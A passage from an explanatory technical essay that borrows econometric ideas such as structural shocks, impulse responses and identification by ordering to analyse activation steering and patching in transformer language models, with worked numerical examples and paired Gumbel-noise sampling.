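# Where and when to intervene in autoregressive models to trace a concept's effects

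## Activations, structural shocks and impulse responses

An autoregressive language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. To produce each token, the model computes many intermediate vectors, called activations. Research in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, suggests that certain directions in the space of these vectors correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a sentiment or a topic. One way to study a concept's effect is to push the activations along its direction, let the model continue, and compare the result with a run that had no push.

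The effect of an intervention depends on where in the model it is made, at which token it begins and how long it lasts. Economists face a similar problem when they study how a surprise rise in interest rates affects unemployment one, four or twelve quarters later, in an economy where most variables affect one another after a delay. Since 1980 they have based much of their method for such questions on two concepts: the structural shock, a disturbance with one distinct cause, and the impulse response, the path of effects that follows a single shock.

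### How a transformer produces text

Most large language models are decoder-only transformers. Such a model is easiest to picture as a grid, with the tokens of the text running from left to right and the layers of the network stacked from bottom to top. Each cell of the grid holds one vector, and the column of vectors above a token is that token's residual stream, which every layer updates in turn. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the vector of token $i$ at layer $\ell$ and give the update in two steps:

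$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The first step, attention, is the only one that carries information between tokens. The second, a small feed-forward network called an MLP, works on each token separately. The subscript $1{:}i$ marks the attention as causal, so token $i$ can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Both steps add to the existing vector instead of overwriting it, so a change made at one layer stays in the stream at later layers unless one of them cancels it.

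In attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's residual stream. The dot product of the current token's query and an earlier token's key gives a score, and the earlier token's weight is proportional to the exponential of that score. The output is the weighted average of the values. Later tokens cannot change an earlier token's key and value, so the software computes them once and stores them in the KV cache for the rest of the generation.

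At the top of the grid, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule then picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while other rules draw at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text and gets its own column in the grid, and the process repeats.

Suppose a researcher alters the vector of token 50 as it enters layer 10. The change travels upwards through layers 10, 11 and so on within the column of token 50. It also travels to the right, because attention at later tokens uses the keys and values of token 50, which are now different from layer 10 upwards. As long as the text stays the same, the change cannot reach the first nine layers of any column or anything to the left of token 50. But if the altered probabilities lead to a different choice of token, that token enters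 at the lowest layer and becomes part of the context for everything after it. Zhu and Zhu point to both routes, the modified representations and the modified text. A change to the last vector in a column can spread only through the text, since no attention layer lies above it.

The grid has many places to intervene, and each cell has its own components. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 1,200 attention heads (units within the attention layers that each compute their own weights) and 76,800 MLP neurons in GPT2-xl, a model that is old and small by present standards.

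### Two ways to change an activation

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. The vector is usually a concept direction multiplied by a number that sets the strength. A common way to compute the direction is to take the mean activation over examples that show the concept and subtract the mean over examples that do not. In a typical case, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) takes the mean activation on a class of test items labelled "derail", subtracts the mean on the remaining items, and scales the result to length one. It then adds $\alpha$ times this direction at layer 40, at every token position, for various values of $\alpha$. The experiment used greedy decoding, which removes randomness from the choice of tokens, and included a run with $\alpha = 0$ to detect any differences between the software that produced the original answers and the software that ran the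 experiment. Steering at every token is a sustained intervention, whereas adding the vector at one token and then letting the model run without further steering is a pulse.

Activation patching replaces an activation instead of adding to it. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as two sentences that differ in one name, stores an activation from the first run, and puts it in the same place in the second. If the second run then gives the first run's answer, the patched activation carried something that matters for the answer. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, cite as a prominent example the 2023 work of Wang and colleagues, who used patching on the small model GPT-2 to find the attention heads it uses to identify who receives something in a sentence. Steering needs a direction chosen beforehand, whereas patching takes its change from a real run, so the change also includes whatever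 else differed between the two inputs.

### Vector autoregressions and their errors

A vector autoregression, or VAR, predicts the current value of each of several time series from past values of all of them, using one linear equation per series. Stock and Watson (2001), in *Vector Autoregressions*, illustrate it with quarterly US data on inflation, unemployment and the central bank's interest rate, with four past quarters in every equation. An equation's error in a given quarter is the part of the series' value that the equation does not predict.

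A language model has something of this form already. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) writes it as one, with the hidden state of each token a function of the tokens in a window before it. The function is anything but linear, though, and a much smaller system is better for seeing what the econometric terms mean. Let $c_t$ be the strength of some concept in the model's activations at token $t$, say hostility, and let $y_t$ be the hostility of the text's tone at that token:

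$$c_t = 0.5\,c_{t-1} + 0.3\,y_{t-1} + e_{c,t}$$
$$y_t = 0.4\,c_t + 0.2\,y_{t-1} + e_{y,t}$$

The coefficients are invented. The concept persists from one token to the next, and the text feeds back into the concept at later tokens. Within a token, the concept influences the tone but not the other way round, because a transformer computes its activations before it picks a token. The disturbances $e_c$ and $e_y$ are independent of each other and of the past. In a real model, part of $e_y$ would come from random sampling. The forward pass is deterministic apart from small numerical differences, so $e_c$ has to represent everything in the context that $c$ and $y$ leave out, plus anything a researcher adds.

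An economist who had only the recorded values of $c$ and $y$ would start by predicting each from the past alone. Substituting the first equation into the second gives what that regression would find for the tone:

$$y_t = 0.2\,c_{t-1} + 0.32\,y_{t-1} + (0.4\,e_{c,t} + e_{y,t})$$

The prediction error for $y$ now combines disturbances in the text with disturbances in the concept that reached the text within the same token. When the tone is more hostile than predicted, we cannot tell from the error alone which kind of disturbance caused it. The errors of the two equations are also correlated, because $e_c$ appears in both.

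Sims (1980), whose *Macroeconomics and Reality* brought VARs into economics, met this problem in a system of six series for the United States and West Germany, including money, output, unemployment and wages. He called the unpredicted part of a series its innovation. The innovations were correlated across equations, so he separated them by ordering the series, with money first and import prices last. Within the same quarter, an innovation could affect only its own series and those after it. He acknowledged that there is "no unique best way to do this". There are $n!$ possible orders for $n$ series, as Stock and Watson note, and all of them fit the data equally well.

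In the small system above, the right order puts the concept first. If the economist puts the tone first instead, and the two disturbances have equal variance, the concept shock appears to have an effect on the tone of 0 at the first token, 0.2 at the second and 0.164 at the third, when the true effects are 0.4, 0.328 and 0.229. Both orders give equally good predictions, so the economist couldn't detect the mistake by checking them.

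### What makes a shock structural

A disturbance is structural when it has a single, nameable cause that is separate from the other causes. Rambachan and Shephard (2020), in *Econometric analysis of potential outcomes time series*, quote a list of requirements from a 2016 survey by Valerie Ramey: a shock must be exogenous with respect to the other variables, current and past, uncorrelated with other shocks, and either unanticipated or news about the future. They then define a shock formally, without assuming a linear model. A treatment $W_t$ is a shock if, given everything observed up to the previous period, its expected value is zero, $\mathbb{E}[W_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] = 0$, and it is independent of how the outcome would respond to each possible course of treatment.

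Prediction errors need not have this property. Researchers get from prediction errors to shocks through identification, meaning the assumptions or research design that let them attribute an observed change to one shock. *Local Projections or VARs?* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, 2025) describes the shock in many identification schemes as a weighted sum of the prediction errors, $\beta' u_t$, with weights $\beta$ that come from the researcher's assumptions, for example about timing or the sign of an effect. The measured series must also contain enough information to reconstruct the true shocks, a condition economists call invertibility.

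Stock and Watson show that the estimated effect of a shock can depend heavily on the assumptions. Using the same data, they estimated the effect of a surprise one-percentage-point rise in the interest rate under two assumptions about the central bank. If it reacts to past inflation and unemployment, unemployment rises by about 0.2 points and most of the slowdown comes in the third year. If it reacts to forecasts of both, unemployment rises by 0.5 points within a year.

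Once a shock has been fixed, the impulse response is the difference it makes to each variable at each later step. Stock and Watson define it as the response to a one-unit increase in one error, which then returns to zero while all other errors stay at zero. That is a pulse. In the small system a unit pulse in the concept sets $c_0 = 1$, and the tone follows at once with $y_0 = 0.4$. At the next token the concept is at $0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.62$ and the tone at $0.4 \times 0.62 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.328$. The same two lines of arithmetic give the rest:

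| Tokens after the pulse | Concept $c$ | Tone $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.328 |
| 2 | 0.408 | 0.229 |
| 3 | 0.273 | 0.155 |

The first column gives the horizon in tokens. After the first few tokens, both responses shrink by about a third at each step and approach zero without changing sign. Because the system is linear, the responses are the same from any starting point, and doubling the pulse doubles them. Economists can compute the path by running the estimated equations forward, as above, or by fitting a separate regression for each horizon, a method called local projection.

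### What control over the shock changes

Economists can rarely create the shocks they want to study. Central banks do not raise interest rates at random, for example, so economists look for events that moved a variable for reasons unrelated to the rest of the economy. Stock and Watson call these "external sources of as-if randomness" in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Causal Effects in Macroeconomics Using External Instruments*. By contrast, a researcher using a language model with open weights can set any activation to any value, then run the same prompt again without the change.

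This eliminates several problems. The researcher decides on the push, so no hidden factor can have caused both the push and the outcome. Such factors have caused serious errors in economics. Early VARs showed inflation rising after the central bank tightened policy. Stock and Watson report the explanation that the bank had seen inflation coming, from information the models left out, and had raised rates in response. The models treated that reaction as a shock. A steering experiment avoids this error if the researcher fixes the place and strength of the push beforehand. If the researcher instead steers whenever the text turns hostile, the push depends on the past and no longer meets Rambachan and Shephard's definition of a shock.

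A transformer can also be run both with and without a shock, whereas an economy has only one history, and what would have happened without the shock has to come from a model of it. With greedy decoding, or with a text given in advance, the difference between the two runs is the effect for that prompt. With random sampling, the average difference over many pairs of runs estimates the effect. A language model can produce as many runs as the budget allows, whereas many applications in economics have only a few hundred observations, as Rambachan and Shephard remark. Invertibility also matters much less, because every activation can be inspected and the shock doesn't have to be inferred from its effects.

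The researcher knows exactly which vector was added, but adding it does not show whether it stands for hostility alone or for hostility together with informality and short sentences. Stock and Watson's question about VARs, what really makes up the shocks, applies here almost unchanged. Lin and Liu describe a case from 2024 in which Makelov and colleagues patched what looked like the right direction for a known feature and got the expected behaviour, then got it again by activating a direction at right angles to the first in the same subspace. According to Lin and Liu, a causal reading of patching assumes that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate a parallel circuit that is normally idle, and that the measured behaviour reflects the property in question. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined has a section that states its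 identification assumptions. Ten hand-picked papers cannot show how common the omission is, and a second round of thirty papers, which also found no such section, relied on little more than their abstracts, but a causal reading needs these assumptions however many papers leave them out.

It is also unclear how large the intervention should be. Sims set his shocks to one standard deviation of the prediction error, so that they were typical of what the economy had experienced. The strength $\alpha$ of a steering vector has no such natural unit, and it is easy to choose one that pushes the activations to values they never take in ordinary use. We also can't measure the response at a single strength and scale it up. *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* (2024) examines what the standard linear estimates mean when the true system is nonlinear and even the sign of an effect can vary. If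 the shock is observed directly, these estimates recover an average of the effects of very small changes, with positive weights over different starting values of the shock. This average is a usable summary, but it doesn't forecast the effect of one large push, and we should expect the two to differ in a transformer because its exponentials and MLPs are nonlinear.

Finally, the researcher has to decide what may change after the push. The econometric impulse response lets everything react. *Semiparametric Inference for Dynamic Causal Effects from Observational Time Series* (2026) contrasts it with the effects studied in the literature on sequential treatments, such as a course of medical care, which depend on the later treatments specified in the comparison. The impulse response includes any effects the first intervention has by changing later treatments. In the small system, 0.12 of the concept's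 value of 0.62 at the second token comes from feedback through the text. If the tone is held at its undisturbed level, the value is 0.5. Both numbers are correct answers to different questions, and an experimenter can produce either with a language model.

### Work that comes close

No published work appears to apply structural vector autoregressions or local projections by name to language-model activations. Treating a steering pulse as a structural shock, and the later change in activations or text as its impulse response, is therefore an argument by analogy rather than a reported finding.

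The nearest thing to a structural VAR of a language model is due to Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*. They assume that the activations at one layer are a linear mixture of hidden concepts $z$, and that the concepts obey

$$z_{t,i} = \sum_{\tau}\sum_{j} B_{i,j,\tau}\, z_{t-\tau,j} + \sum_{j} M_{i,j}\, z_{t,j} + \epsilon_{t,i}$$

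with independent noise terms $\epsilon$. An econometrician would recognise the form at once: $B$ holds the effects of earlier tokens, $M$ the effects within a token, and the noise terms are the structural shocks. Under assumptions that include sparse links between concepts, the concepts are recoverable up to their order and scale. The team fitted the system to 50 million tokens' worth of activations from Pythia-160M, a small open model, looking back up to 20 tokens. It found, for example, a link of 0.81 from adjectives of nationality to the nouns that tend to follow them, and in legal texts a link from "appeals" to "affirmed".

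It is doubtful that these links are effects inside the model. The text came from a fixed corpus, so "affirmed" would have appeared where it did regardless of the activations at "appeals", and a regular pattern in legal prose is enough to produce the coefficient. Intervening on the earlier activation would settle the question, but the reported links are not based on such an intervention. Song and colleagues also kept only the largest coefficient across the 20 distances, which suits a search for links but discards the timing that an impulse response is supposed to show.

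Other work shares half of the idea. *DMDIntel* (2026) treats the hidden states along a text as a dynamical system in which each state approximately determines the next, and breaks the fitted system into modes to interpret text classification. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses mathematics from control engineering, but its time steps are the model's layers. It intervenes on the final token and considers only the next token as output. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) interprets next-token prediction as Granger causality, the econometric term for one series helping to predict another. This concerns prediction, not the effects of interventions. Lin and Liu name econometrics as a model for stating assumptions, but explicitly leave its estimation methods aside.

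*Priors in Time* (2025) reports that activations in two pretrained models were not stationary. Their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, rose steadily with position in the text. This is a problem for fitting a VAR with a single set of coefficients for all positions. A researcher who intervenes directly can measure the response from pairs of runs without fitting coefficients, but the finding is still a reason to expect identical pulses at token 20 and token 2,000 to have different effects.

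## Deciding which effect to measure

If the same pulse can have different effects at token 20 and token 2,000, a concept has no single effect to measure. The effect depends on where the researcher applies the pulse and what they allow to change afterwards. *Nonlinear Impulse Response Functions* (Potter, 1998) lists four definitions of the impulse response from macroeconomics. All four contain the same information in a linear system, but each contains different information in a nonlinear one. A researcher who steers a transformer therefore needs to decide which effect to measure before choosing layers and strengths.

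### Four effects of one push

Suppose a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream at one token of a text. The quickest way to measure its effect is to compare the next-token probabilities with and without the vector. Two forward passes give the exact answer, because the model has not yet sampled anything. The researcher can also keep feeding in the same text and compare the predictions at later tokens, where the vector can act only through the keys and values it has altered. In free-running generation, each run continues from its own tokens, so the two texts may diverge. Finally, the researcher can add the vector at every token.

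| Effect | What the researcher holds fixed | Question it answers | Change in tone, small system |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the next token, fixed-text run | The text up to the push | Does the concept change what the model is about to write? | 0.4 |
| On later tokens, fixed-text run | The whole text, including everything after the push | How much of the push does the model still carry if the wording stays the same? | 0.1 |
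| In free-running generation, after a pulse | The prompt and the sampling rule | What does one brief push do to the rest of the text? | 0.229 |
| Of a sustained intervention, free-running | The prompt, the sampling rule and the schedule of pushes | How does the model write while the push continues? | 0.957 |

The last column uses the two invented equations for hostility and tone from the previous section, with a push of one unit. The first row gives the response at the token of the push, and the others give it two tokens later. In the fixed-text rows, "tone" means the tone the model would have chosen, since the text cannot change. With the text fixed, the concept has halved twice after two tokens, to 0.25, and shifts the preferred tone by 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. Letting the text respond more than doubles this shift. A push at all three tokens gives the sum of the single responses, 0.4 + 0.328 +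 0.229 = 0.957.

That sum is valid only because the system is linear. In a transformer, the second push acts on a model that the first has already changed, so the researcher has to run the sustained intervention and can't just add up the effects of separate pulses. Comparing the sizes of a steering effect and a patching effect also makes little sense when the steering lasted for a whole answer and the patch was applied at one token.

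### Treatment paths and potential outcomes

Rambachan and Shephard provide a notation that keeps these quantities apart. They collect all treatments up to time $t$ in a path $w_{1:t}$ and write $Y_t(w_{1:t})$ for the outcome that would occur at time $t$ under that path. This is a potential outcome, and a causal effect is the difference between the potential outcomes of two paths. Let $a$ and $a'$ be two possible paths from some earlier step up to time $t$, and let $W_{\text{past}}$ stand for the treatments that really happened before that step. The effect is

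$$\tau = Y_t(W_{\text{past}},\, a) - Y_t(W_{\text{past}},\, a')$$

The two paths may differ in their first treatment and also in all the later ones.

For steering, the treatment at each token is the strength $\alpha$ of the added vector. Over three tokens, a pulse compares the treatment path $(\alpha, 0, 0)$ with $(0, 0, 0)$, and a sustained intervention compares $(\alpha, \alpha, \alpha)$ with $(0, 0, 0)$. A third option compares $(\alpha, \alpha, \alpha)$ with $(0, \alpha, \alpha)$, which measures the effect of steering the first token when the later two are steered either way. Rambachan and Shephard point out that some earlier work defined the potential outcome as a function of only one past treatment. That notation can't express an effect of steering at token 50 that depends on whether token 51 is also steered.

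The framework needs two main assumptions. The first is that later treatments do not affect earlier outcomes, which causal attention guarantees. The second is that, given the past, the choice of treatment is independent of the potential outcomes. Fixing the treatment schedule in advance ensures this.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) describes a language model as a system of structural equations in which a researcher may replace the parameters, the tokens, or both. In these terms, a fixed-text run is a double intervention, because it changes an activation and also sets every later token to a given value. Such runs can help separate the text channel from the hidden-state channel, as discussed later.

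### Averaging over what happens next

In free-running generation, the outcome also depends on random draws that come after the push. Potter explains why this complicates the impulse response. Let a series follow $Y_{t+1} = f(Y_t) + V_{t+1}$, where $f$ is nonlinear and $V$ is a random disturbance. If a shock raises $Y_t$ by $\delta$, the difference two steps later is

$$f\big(f(Y_t+\delta)+V_{t+1}\big) - f\big(f(Y_t)+V_{t+1}\big)$$

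In a linear system $V_{t+1}$ would cancel. Here it stays, so the same shock has a different effect for each possible future. Potter's solution is to average over the futures. Koop, Pesaran and Potter (1996), in *Impulse response analysis in nonlinear multivariate models*, extended the idea to several series, and economists know the result as the generalized impulse response:

$$GI(h, \delta, x) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{t+h} \mid \delta, x] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{t+h} \mid x]$$

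Here $h$ is the horizon and $x$ is the history, meaning everything that happened before the shock. The response can depend on the history and on the size and sign of $\delta$, so *More Potent Monetary Policy?* (2007), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, first picks a history, using the actual values of the lagged variables at some past date.

For a language model, the analogous history is the prompt plus any text before the push, and the later disturbances are the random draws that select each later token. The difference between the average outcomes with and without the push, over many runs of one prompt, therefore estimates the response for that history. Koop and colleagues define the response as a difference between two forecasts, which need not be a causal effect. Rambachan and Shephard show that, under assumptions about how treatments arise, this difference matches their causal response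 function with zero as the comparison treatment. A steering experiment can be designed to satisfy these assumptions.

We still have to choose a baseline. Gonçalves, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric Local Projections*, contrast two definitions of the average response. One adds $\delta$ to whatever value the shock takes, $\mathbb{E}[Y(\varepsilon+\delta) - Y(\varepsilon)]$. The other starts from a fixed value, usually zero, and compares $Y(\delta)$ with $Y(0)$. The two agree if the response is linear. In one of their examples, a shock $x$ immediately changes the outcome by $0.5x - 0.4x^3$, and $\delta = 2$. Starting from zero, the response is $1 - 3.2 = -2.2$. Averaged over shocks from a standard normal distribution, it is $-4.6$. Gonçalves and colleagues prefer the average because they think a baseline should be what we would expect if nobody had disturbed the system.

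A similar distinction arises in interpretability. Adding a steering vector shifts the activation from its existing value, as in the first definition. Clamping the concept to zero in one run and to a high value in the other follows the second definition, and neither run shows the model as it normally behaves. The unmodified model is the better baseline for measuring what a concept adds to ordinary behaviour.

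### Paired runs with the same randomness

Averaging over random draws can take many runs. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, A and B, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and steering changes both to 0.5. If we sample once from each version independently, the two choices differ with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. But two independent samples from the unsteered model already differ 48% of the time, so steering raises the rate by only 2 percentage points.

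The remedy is to use the same randomness in both runs, which the Gumbel-max construction makes possible. The model gives every token a score, called a logit. For each token, the sampler draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, computes $-\ln(-\ln u)$, which is a draw from the Gumbel distribution, and adds it to the logit. It then picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the same probability as ordinary sampling. All the randomness is now in a list of numbers that the researcher can store, and for a given model and prompt, the list determines the text. Ravfogel and colleagues change the model and replay the same list to obtain the text that the changed model would have produced with the same random draws.

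With two tokens, only the difference between their noise values matters, and we can convert it to a number $r$ between 0 and 1. The unsteered model picks A if $r$ is below 0.6, and the steered model picks A if $r$ is below 0.5. They disagree only when $r$ is between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens a tenth of the time. This rate equals the shift in A's probability, so no method of pairing could produce less disagreement.

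For larger vocabularies, Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, derive the exact probability that the two runs agree on a token. With probabilities $p$ and $q$ it is

$$\Pr[\text{same token}] = \sum_j \frac{1}{\sum_i \max(p_i/p_j,\; q_i/q_j)}$$

where $j$ runs over the tokens that both versions can produce. For the example this gives 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. With more than two tokens the pairing may fall short of the optimum, but the loss has a limit. If steering moves a total of 0.1 of the probability from some tokens to others, the runs disagree at least 10% and at most about 18% of the time.

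Using the same noise for both runs in a pair leaves the average effect unchanged and makes the estimate more precise. If each run scores 1 for choosing A and 0 otherwise, the expected difference between the two runs is 0.1 with either method. The variance of that difference is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49 with independent draws and 0.09 with shared noise. A standard error of 0.01 requires 4,900 independent pairs or 900 pairs with shared noise.

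Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that coupling reduces the variance of the difference between two scores by twice their covariance. When they compared models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on three benchmarks, coupling let them reach the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples. They did not compare steered and unsteered versions of one model, but their theory predicts gains when two models are similar enough, at least for one-token answers, and a mildly steered model is very similar to the original. Running both versions with the same random seed is often enough to couple them, provided the sampler uses the random numbers in the same order.

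The gain should shrink over long texts. Once the two texts differ, the noise for position 30 is applied to two different contexts, and if a sentence is one word longer in one text, the words after it no longer line up with the same noise in the other. *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) addresses part of this by carrying most of the noise over from one position to the next and redrawing only the value of the token just chosen.

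Ravfogel and colleagues also handle texts whose noise was not recorded. They randomly draw noise values that would have produced the observed tokens, then replay them. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses this replay to generate variants of student writing. It changes the target score in the prompt but keeps the noise, so that the new text stays close to the original.

In their main experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues gave GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b the first five words of Wikipedia sentences and compared continuations of up to 25 tokens before and after several interventions. These included steering for gender, steering for honesty, and editing a single fact in the weights. The prompts had little to do with any of the targets, so a precise intervention should have left the texts almost unchanged. The fact edits were the most precise, but they still changed about 10 to 15% of the text. In a second experiment,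 the prompts concerned the edited fact, which moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Details of the museum's founding also differed, with Bernard le Gendre establishing it in 1308 in one sentence and Pope Hadrian establishing it in 1108 in its counterpart.

### What the pairing assumes

These last results concern individual pairs of texts, and they depend on assuming the Gumbel construction. A model's probabilities do not determine what it would have written with the same random numbers. For example, a sampler could pick A when $r$ is below 0.6 in the unsteered run, but when $r$ is *above* 0.5 in the steered run. The probabilities of A are still 0.6 and 0.5, and the average effect is still 0.1, but the runs now disagree nine times out of ten.

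Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is general in causal inference. Two systems can respond identically, on average, to every possible intervention and still imply different counterfactuals for a particular case. They defend Gumbel noise by its long use in models of human choice and by its simplicity. Unlike the perverse sampler above, the construction also has the advantage of counterfactual stability, which means that if the sampler chose a token and steering makes that token more probable relative to every other, the sampler still chooses it.

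A researcher who wants only an average effect can ignore how steered and unsteered outputs are paired, since every valid pairing gives the same average. The pairing does matter for claims such as "steering changed 12% of the tokens" or "this answer would have been polite without steering", so an honest report of such a claim names the sampler.

Greedy decoding also removes the randomness from paired runs, but it shows only whether the most probable token changed. In the Gumbel construction, it amounts to giving every token the same noise. If steering lowers A's probability from 0.6 to 0.51, greedy decoding shows no effect, but if steering lowers it to 0.49, the choice flips every time. The two shifts are nearly the same size, at 9 and 11 percentage points.

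Potter rejects the econometric counterpart of greedy decoding, which sets all shocks after the first to zero. Without shocks, a small change in a parameter can switch a nonlinear equation's long-run behaviour from a stable value to chaos. It is also unclear what distribution of cases such a path represents. Both objections seem to apply to a language model that always takes its top token, since changing one early token can redirect everything that follows. The greedy response is the right quantity to measure for a system that will run with greedy decoding, but for a system that samples, it describes only one of many possible paths, and perhaps an unusual one.

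### Choosing the outcome

So far the outcome $Y$ has been a token or an abstract score. In practice, researchers use three main kinds of measurement, and the choice depends partly on the effect they are studying. For example, a fixed-text run produces no new text to judge.

The log-probability margin is the logarithm of one token's probability minus that of another, such as "yes" and "no". In the two-token example, it falls from 0.41 to 0 as A's probability drops from 60% to 50%. Measuring it requires no sampling, and it can reveal shifts too small to change any word. However, it covers only two tokens. If steering made both ten times less likely and "Well" became the most likely first token, the margin would stay the same. Equal changes in the margin can also correspond to very different changes in behaviour. The same fall of 0.41 would take a token at 99% only to 98.5%. Reporting the probabilities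 next to the margin makes both problems visible.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from the activations. It can follow the concept at every token, even where the text shows no sign of it. But a probe can also respond to the intervention itself. If the researcher adds a hostility vector and then reads hostility at the same token, the reading goes up because the vector is still in the residual stream, whether or not the model uses it. Readings at later tokens are more informative, because the change had to get there through attention or the text.

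A probe can read a concept from a part of the model that has little effect on the output. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) studied how seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters represent the time scale of a situation, such as "this afternoon" or "in a decade". At the best layer in every model, probes distinguished short from long time scales with at least 98.8% accuracy. They then ranked the attention heads by how well a probe could read the time scale from a head's output, and separately by how much patching the head changed the model's output. The two top-ten lists had few or no heads in common. Some of the gap may come from redundancy, because patching one head changes the output little if other heads do the same job. In Pythia-12B, the gap appeared only with a stricter threshold for which heads count as causal. The results are still a good reason not to treat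 a higher probe reading as evidence that the model's behaviour has changed.

Having a person or another model read the output and score it for the concept comes closest to measuring what most people want to know. Unlike a margin between two tokens, this score can detect hostility in any wording. However, it misses changes that don't appear in the text, and it needs many samples. A judge who also reacts to length or fluency will attribute changes in those to the concept. Comparing the text before and after the intervention, as Ravfogel and colleagues did, requires no judge but counts all changes equally, whether or not they relate to the concept.

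Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that when a judge compares two texts side by side, the win rate can differ between coupled and independent runs, however many samples one collects. In the two-token example, suppose the judge prefers A and declares a tie when both texts have the same token. The unsteered model wins 30% of comparisons and loses 20% with independent draws, but wins 10% and loses none with shared noise. The gap between wins and losses is ten points both times, but the win rate alone would make the effect look three times as large with independent draws. Scoring each text separately avoids this problem because the average difference in scores does not depend on how the runs are paired.

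### Why the average over prompts can mislead

Most experiments average over a set of prompts, so effects in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a judge scores replies for hostility, and steering raises the probability of a hostile score by 0.1 on the half of the prompts where the user is rude. On the other half, the added hostility produces curt refusals, which the judge scores as neutral, and the probability falls by 0.1. The average effect is zero, even though steering changes the model's behaviour on every prompt.

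A similar cancellation occurs in econometrics. *How Well Are State-Dependent Local Projections Capturing Nonlinearities?* (2026) examines a vector autoregression with added quadratic terms, which make the response to a shock depend on the state of the economy. When the weights are symmetric, the contributions of the quadratic terms average to zero, so an ordinary linear regression for each horizon recovers the same response as if those terms were absent, no matter how much data is used.

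Potter suggests treating the generalized impulse response as a random quantity, with one value for each history, and studying its distribution. For a language model, this means estimating the effect for each prompt and reporting the spread, or at least the share of prompts with a negative effect. This requires several pairs of runs per prompt, because otherwise sampling noise would be mistaken for variation between prompts. In the two-token example, 100 coupled pairs give a standard error of 0.03 for a single prompt, which is small enough to distinguish an effect of 0.1 from zero, while 100 independent pairs give 0.07, which is too large.

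Shared noise can also reveal effects that cancel out in the average. In the example of the rude and polite users, coupled runs would disagree about a tenth of the time on every prompt, even though the average effect is zero. Frequent disagreement with an average effect near zero is a reason to look at prompts separately. If the researcher then groups the prompts, the groups should be based on features of the prompts themselves, because the push has already affected the steered text.

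The average also depends on which prompts are included. If the effect is +0.1 on 70% of the prompts and −0.1 on the other 30%, the average is +0.04. With the same model, vector and strength, a set of prompts with those proportions reversed gives an average of −0.04.

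## Making the intervention represent one concept

The choice of outcome and prompts determines how to measure the response to a push, but the push itself also needs checking, because the response reflects everything in the vector. Economists face a similar problem, since their prediction errors also mix several causes. They separate these causes with identification schemes, each of which relies on an assumption from outside the data. The versions of these schemes for language models are arguments by analogy, and some are much more credible than others.

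### Ordering the variables

In the invented system for hostility and tone, the past fails to predict $u_c = e_c$ of the concept and $u_y = 0.4e_c + e_y$ of the tone. If both disturbances have a variance of one, the covariance matrix of these errors is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 1.16 \end{pmatrix}$$

An economist can estimate $\Sigma$ but wants $B$, the matrix of each shock's immediate effect on each variable, where $\Sigma = BB'$. With two variables, $B$ has four entries but $\Sigma$ has only three distinct numbers, so the economist must add one restriction. With $n$ variables, the economist needs $n(n-1)/2$ restrictions (Wróblewska and Kwiatkowski, 2024, *Identification of structural shocks in Bayesian VEC models with two-state Markov-switching heteroskedasticity*).

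Recursive ordering sets one entry to zero, so that the second shock cannot affect the first variable immediately. The two possible orders give

$$B_{\text{concept first}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_{\text{tone first}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.928 & 0.371 \\ 0 & 1.077 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column holds the effects of the concept shock and the second those of the text shock. Both matrices reproduce $\Sigma$. Putting the concept first recovers its true immediate effect on the tone, 0.4, while putting the tone first removes that effect and produces a false effect in the other direction, with a typical text shock immediately raising the concept by 0.371.

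A transformer's architecture settles this choice of ordering. Katsouris (2024), in *Structural Analysis of Vector Autoregressive Models*, explains that two equations are recursive only if no path carries a shock from one of them to the other's variable. A forward pass runs only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, so the concept must come before the sampled token, an ordering more secure than most in economics.

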